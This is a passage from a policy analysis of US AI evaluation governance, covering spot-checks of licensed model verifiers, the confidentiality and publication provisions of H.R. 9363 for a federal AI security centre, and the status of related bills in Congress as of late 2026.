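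To license verifiers well, officials must be able to tell good testing from bad, so the scheme would need the expertise it might otherwise let the government do without. One remedy is to give the US centre each verifier's test code and full findings, and have its staff repeat one review in five. With 20 models a year, the four repeat reviews would take 960 person-days, or about five evaluators. That is far less work than testing every model, and verifiers would not know in advance which reviews the government would check. A few officials could also work alongside the embedded evaluators, under the same confidentiality rules, and bring their methods back to the government.

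### Bills to give the US centre a legal basis

In early December 2026 the US centre still had no statute of its own. The bill that has made the most progress, H.R. 9363 (the AI Security and Innovation Act), would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

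The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give voluntary disclosure a legal basis. The centre could sign agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests, but it would have no power to regulate or enforce. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. The law would expire after five years.

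The text also helps slightly with recruitment. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. That is fewer than half the 36 evaluators in the earlier staffing estimate. Obernolte proposed removing the limit and raising the bill's authorised budget, but withdrew both amendments because the right figures were not yet clear.

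The bill's confidentiality clause goes further than most protections developers have now. Freedom-of-information law would not apply to anything a company gave the centre, and the centre could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. This should encourage disclosure, but the text makes no exception for crimes or for facts a regulator had found independently. A developer could tell the centre about a dangerous fault and later argue in court that a state attorney-general had no right to act on it.

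Publication would remain optional. The centre would at least have its own legal authority to publish evaluations, but the director would decide whether to release them, and nothing would stop the White House from pressing the director not to. A developer might also claim that a critical report revealed information it had shared in confidence. It would be better to require the centre to publish summaries, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker.

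The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), the first draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, combined a statute for the centre with duties for developers. They later split it into 11 bills for different committees, so Congress could pass the centre's bill without the reporting duties, or the duties without the money and staff to use the reports. A separate bill published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, which might strengthen the centre or compete with it for the same specialists.

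Saxena reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte said a combined version might be ready for a vote in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports and disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors, while leaving stricter state laws in place. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the result.
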